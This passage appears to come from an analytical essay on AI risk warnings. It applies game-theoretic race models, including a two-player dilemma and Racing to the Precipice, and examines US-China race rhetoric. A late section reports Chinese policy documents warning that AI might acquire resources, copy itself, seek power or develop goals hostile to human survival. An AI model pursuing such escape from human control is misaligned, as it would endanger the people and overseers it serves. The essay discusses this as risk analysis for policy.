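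The ozone layer is a much clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. We know the danger was real because scientists measured the damage before the restrictions took effect and understand the chemistry behind it.

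Some of Lewis's failed predictions fall between these two. The famines that people feared in the 1960s were smaller than predicted partly because researchers bred more productive wheat and rice, and some did so because they feared famine. The writers who had said nothing could be done were still wrong.

Few AI cases show clearly whether a warning prevented harm or was a false alarm. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and later reported no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that caution worked or that there was little to prevent. The 2023 pause letter is easier to judge. Developers went on to train models more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause can't explain why there has been no catastrophe since. The signatories didn't predict one by 2026, but its absence is some evidence that going beyond GPT-4 was less dangerous than the most worried of them feared.

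A warning can also be justified when the danger never arrives, even if nobody's actions prevented it. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people living near La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean, but the feared eruption didn't follow. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, later reviewers judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn before deadly eruptions elsewhere brought lasting criticism.

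### Whether dates and high probabilities cost trust

The same volcano research is relevant to how people who warn about AI should express themselves. People comply less when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and openness about uncertainty can preserve a forecaster's credibility. The reception of *AI 2027* fits this only in part, because openness doesn't help much with readers who see only the headline. Its authors had stressed their uncertainty several times, but they had put a year in the title, and the newspapers treated a later estimate as a retreat.

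Companies take the same risk. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. It was also unclear how likely Anthropic thought its prediction was. Wording such as "we expect" suggests a probability above 50 percent, while other statements sounded less confident. Without a stated probability, critics can hold the company to its most confident wording, and the company can respond that it meant something weaker.

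Vaguer predictions are harder to test. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. If 2027 ends quietly, he could say that the chance to decide has passed and the consequences are still to come, and nobody could prove him wrong. In November 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI professionally. If he meant 10 percent and neither happens by the end of May 2027, that should hardly count against him, but many people will remember it as a failed prediction.

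Yudkowsky and Soares avoid giving dates. They predict only what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, so quiet years before then can't refute them. But their near-certainty about that outcome loses them some support among people who share their worry, such as MacAskill.

Dropping dates and numbers altogether would also be a loss. Nobody could have graded *AI 2027* without its dates, and Hubinger's figure for the next decade helped the September warning reach a huge audience. Governments also need to know roughly when to be ready. Mowshowitz advises making plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Someone who warns in that way, attaching a probability to the date, will have much less to retract in January 2028 if it hasn't arrived.

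## What disbelief does to the argument about racing

The usual reasons for scepticism weaken different parts of the case against racing. People who find the warnings alarmist doubt that AI is dangerous. People who distrust AI companies doubt that a company would keep a promise to slow down. People whose party leaders present China as a rival have a reason to doubt that China would agree to any limit.

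The warning about an AI race assumes that AI is dangerous, that competitors cut corners, and that nobody can safely stop alone. Doubting the danger therefore contradicts the warning, but distrusting the companies or China is consistent with it. That distrust makes the remedy, an agreement between rivals, less credible. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but expects rivals to break any agreement may decide that winning is the only protection left.

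Party leaders can change their message about China quickly. Earlier in 2026, Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By November, Bessent was telling reporters what Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed about AI. It's unclear how much either message changed what voters believe about China.

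### A game with two players

In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, which could be companies or states, each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 5 points. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gets 10 and the careful one gets nothing. If both are fast, neither gains on the other and each gets 5. But if either is fast, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each loses 100 points, so each loses 100p on average.

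| A's choice | B's choice | A's points without a disaster | A's average if p = 2% | A's average if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | Careful | 10 | 8 | –10 |
| Careful | Fast | 0 | –2 | –20 |
| Fast | Fast | 5 | 3 | –15 |

At 2 percent, A does better by being fast whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both are fast and get 3 points each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

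At 20 percent, A does better by being careful if B is careful (5 against –10), but by being fast if B is fast (–15 against –20). Mutual care is stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it, but a race is stable too. Mutual care becomes stable at 5 percent, where being fast against a careful rival (10 – 100p) is worth the same as being careful (5). That threshold depends on the invented numbers, and would be 0.5 percent if a disaster subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100.

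*Guardrails for the machine age*, a September 2026 editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, calls the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma and argues that no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence. If both sides believed that, and thought racing would likely produce one, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would want to be careful as long as the other was.

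A also has to judge the probability, q, that B will be careful. If B is careful, A gains 100p – 5 points by being careful too. If B is fast, A loses 5 points by being careful. Being careful is the better choice when q(100p – 5) is greater than 5(1 – q), which simplifies to p × q > 5 percent. If A puts the danger at 10 percent, it should be careful only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. That threshold falls to 25 percent if A puts the danger at 20 percent, and rises to about 83 percent if A puts it at 6 percent.

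Because the two numbers multiply, low trust can cancel out a strong belief in the danger. Suppose A puts the danger at 20 percent and B puts it at 2 percent. B's disbelief is enough to start a race, because B will go fast whatever A does. Once A realises this, it will go fast too, even though it expects to lose 15 points on average.

The race can start even if neither side dismisses the danger. Suppose both sides put the danger at 20 percent, but each sees only a one-in-five chance that the other takes it seriously enough to be careful. Multiplying the two gives 4 percent, so both race.

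Public ridicule could do harm even if it persuades nobody. A foreign government deciding how careful to be will probably pay more attention to an American president who calls the danger a hoax than to polls in which most Americans put safety before staying ahead. It might therefore underestimate how many Americans would support an agreement. An official can also mistake a rival's public concern for a trick.

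People who argue for racing to win think that losing would be much worse than getting nothing. Suppose the loser of a race loses 50 points, and that if both sides are fast, each has an even chance of winning. With the danger at 10 percent, A would now have to be about 86 percent sure that B will be careful, up from 50 percent. Mutual care is still stable above a 5 percent danger, but reaching it takes much more trust.

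### Builders who say they believe

Some people who run AI companies put the danger well above 5 percent and build AI anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers why, and gives Elon Musk as one example. He said in June 2025 that AI was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. In the game, his q would be zero, so no estimate of the danger could make him careful.

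Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations are partly true but overdone, and that the industry has also got used to extreme risk. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and presented the remaining 75 to 90 percent as good news. By comparison, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that some executives accept the arguments without really expecting to die. They cite a remark by someone about to start a leading AI company, that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief or horror in the remark. If they're right, these executives act on a lower probability of catastrophe than the one they give in public. But nobody can observe this directly, and a flippant remark is poor evidence of what someone believes.

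They also distrust the reply that China will build superintelligence if American companies don't, because OpenAI's founders didn't give that reason at the start. But according to Transformer, *The New Yorker* reported that by 2017 Sam Altman was already telling American intelligence officials that China had an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

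### Doubting the prize as well as the danger

Disbelief doesn't always encourage racing, because people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic often doubt that it could bring world domination either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this view the replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will take over many human jobs, perhaps with great benefits, but won't cause extinction or let one state control all the others.

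If the winner's prize in the two-player game is 2 points instead of 10, and the other rewards are cut in proportion, the threshold for mutual care falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. So a thorough sceptic, who has less to fear from AI, also has less reason to hurry.

American policy has shown something like this effect. Transformer reports that the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would keep a lasting advantage, so it restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips too. A government that expected the first AGI to bring a lasting advantage would probably not want its rival to have those chips. Sacks,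 the adviser best known for mocking "doomers", therefore wanted a milder race than some officials who took AGI seriously.

Rendall and colleagues identify another advantage of disbelief. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might attack the rival's data centres before that happened, even at some risk of nuclear war. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are more likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes such an attack less likely. But the same complacency could lead them to ignore the risk of losing control.

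The belief most likely to produce a race is that AI will be enormously powerful but not especially dangerous. Trump came close to this in September 2026, when he called the danger a hoax and said that whoever wins super intelligence wins. Some Chinese companies may hold a similar view. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. That impression is one blogger's reading of public remarks, so it can't show what the companies privately expect.

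### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows for degrees of caution and any number of competing teams. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a set maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

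Armstrong and colleagues also account for how much teams mind losing, which they call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these results.

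| Number of teams | Enmity | Safety level each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A higher μ makes every result safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, and enmity and μ both set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when both teams learn their own and each other's capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is a problem for people who warn about a race, because they often publicise how close the competitors are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy interferes with building the trust competitors need to reach an agreement.

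One result from the model favours Aschenbrenner's argument for racing to win. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles the safety level until it reaches its maximum of 1. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, similarly argues that a tight race is the most dangerous kind and that every month of lead matters for safety. But the model assigns capability by chance, and it doesn't include what a country would have to do to get a large lead or how its rival would respond.

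Disbelief plays no part in the model either, since every team knows the exact risk it is taking. The paper therefore corrects the two-player example by implying that convincing everyone of the danger might not stop a race. Rivals who would hate to see each other win may knowingly take the risk. In that case, reducing hostility or merging teams would help more than another warning.

The model is easy to adjust for disbelief, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose all the teams believe in only a share k of the true risk. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the safety level they choose falls by (1 – k)/k. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, believing in 80 percent of the risk cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the true chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. If they believe in only two-thirds of it, they take no precautions. Modest underestimates have such a large effect because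 they make cutting corners look less dangerous and winning look more valuable.

### What these models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a vague idea of each other's abilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and react to each other over time. The model has only one race with one prize, so no team can build a reputation or punish a rival for breaking a promise.

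*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added some of these features. Its race has many rounds. Playing safe reduces a player's payoff and slows their progress, while unsafe players risk a disaster and may lose a round's gains if caught. Some players start safe and then copy their rival's move from the previous round.

The results depend heavily on how close the final prize is. Suppose it is close and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. When the chance of disaster is above 33 percent, the players would all be better off if everyone was safe, but they mostly choose safety only when it is above 78 percent. Enforcing safety would help everyone between those figures, but would leave them worse off on average below 33 percent. When the prize is far away, safe players and those who copy their rivals usually do better, because steady gains matter more than finishing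 first.

Saying that superintelligence is only a year or two away is an argument for restraint, but it also gives competitors a reason to hurry. That doesn't make it wrong to say if it's true.

All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. A real government must deal with voters, companies and officials who disagree, and an election can replace a careful leader with one who wants to move faster. The models also leave out inspections. If outsiders can check that a company or a state is keeping its promise, its rivals don't need to trust it, so distrust becomes a reason to demand inspections and not necessarily a reason to race. Checking a data centre may be harder than counting missiles, though, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

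### Whether talk of a race encourages one

If beliefs about a rival can produce a race, talking about a race may be risky in itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of race language from those of an actual race. Both the language and the race might encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. To encourage cooperation, they look for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI.

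A 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), goes further and argues that the real danger for each country is the perception of a race, not the prospect of falling behind, because that perception will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Although it takes a race very seriously, the article dismisses an AI takeover, telling readers that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising".

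Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later developed the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He describes the race to decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no rival could overcome, as a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. If the United States acts as though China is racing, China may decide that it must race too.

An article in Transformer, drawing on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces who has used the story of an AI race with China. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, arguing that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. These companies had money at stake, though that alone doesn't make what they said false.

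There is less evidence that the story has changed China's behaviour. The article's best example comes from a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, shortly after the United States published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint is plausible, but it is one person's remark, relayed by an American researcher who was there.

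People who worry about AI have also contributed to the story of a race between the US and China. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, for covering their competition in a way that encouraged a mindset of conflict. These examples give some support to the charge that warnings encourage states to race. However, the chip controls were meant to slow China down, and American companies had begun using China as an argument against regulation by 2018, well before warnings of extinction became prominent.

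The obvious reply is that the competition is real, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would still be trying to overtake each other if everyone stopped using the word "race". Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accept that talk of a race reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals.

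This reply works better for companies than for states. The companies' behaviour is public, and most of it doesn't depend on what anyone says about China. It is much less certain that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and a careless warning could help to make that true. The GovAI experiment tested only Americans, so it can't show how Chinese officials react to such warnings.

Some critics object that "race" is a poor description. Writers in Lawfare point out that a race has a finish line, while military AI keeps accumulating dangerous capabilities with no fixed end. They also note that knowledge about AI leaks quickly, so a lead is hard to keep. People who expect recursive self-improvement would reply that this could be a finish line if the first company or country to achieve it pulled permanently ahead.

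### Whether racing would bring security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) sets aside the dispute over the word and asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country safer. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards improves national security.

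He disputes the idea of a lasting lead with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules for a lead of a few months has made a poor trade. Yet a small gap can make racing fiercer, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice* when the leader can see a close rival. Countries may therefore race even though the figures give them a good reason not to.

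Abiri also argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and compares them to environmental standards for cars. If that is generally true, it weakens the race warning as well as the case for deregulation, because companies would have little reason to skip safety work that took hardly any time. Probably some rules help companies and others slow them down, and the race warning is about the ones that slow them down.

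On national security, Abiri argues that the same missing safeguards would expose a country to its enemies' cyberattacks and propaganda, later to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They describe three risks of a race: the rival might win, the competition might lead to war, and both sides might lose control of the machines. Only the first risk gives a country a reason to go faster.

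Enemies have cooperated on safety before. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues, who give this example, think countries could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, even if they can't agree to slow down. This would require less trust than a limit on development, but some of those methods might also make a rival's AI more useful.

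### What Chinese officials say about the danger

The claim that China would never cooperate is partly about what its leaders believe, and their public statements are some evidence of those beliefs. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, traces how those statements developed.

In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator said it couldn't rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A later expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

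In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

The strongest statement came in a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to jacquesthibs, the essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten their survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay didn't call for slowing down.

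Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail. The Standard notes that the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva and agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

China does sometimes cooperate on AI, and its officials don't treat loss of control as a Western fantasy. But this doesn't show that it would accept a limit on its own progress. Officials can say that a danger can't be ruled out without committing to anything, and a country that is slightly behind has an obvious reason to want the leader to slow down. Chinese officials also see American AI as a threat. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could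 endanger China's critical infrastructure, which could be an argument for catching up as easily as for an agreement.

China's economic plans don't look like preparations for a race to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main strategy for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI, and that the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as it probably would if it were racing. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. But those plans could change if officials became convinced that the first superintelligence would decide everything, and *Qiushi*'s readers have now heard that an intelligence explosion is possible. Washington hasn't proposed slowing its own companies, so nobody has tested whether Beijing would slow its companies too.
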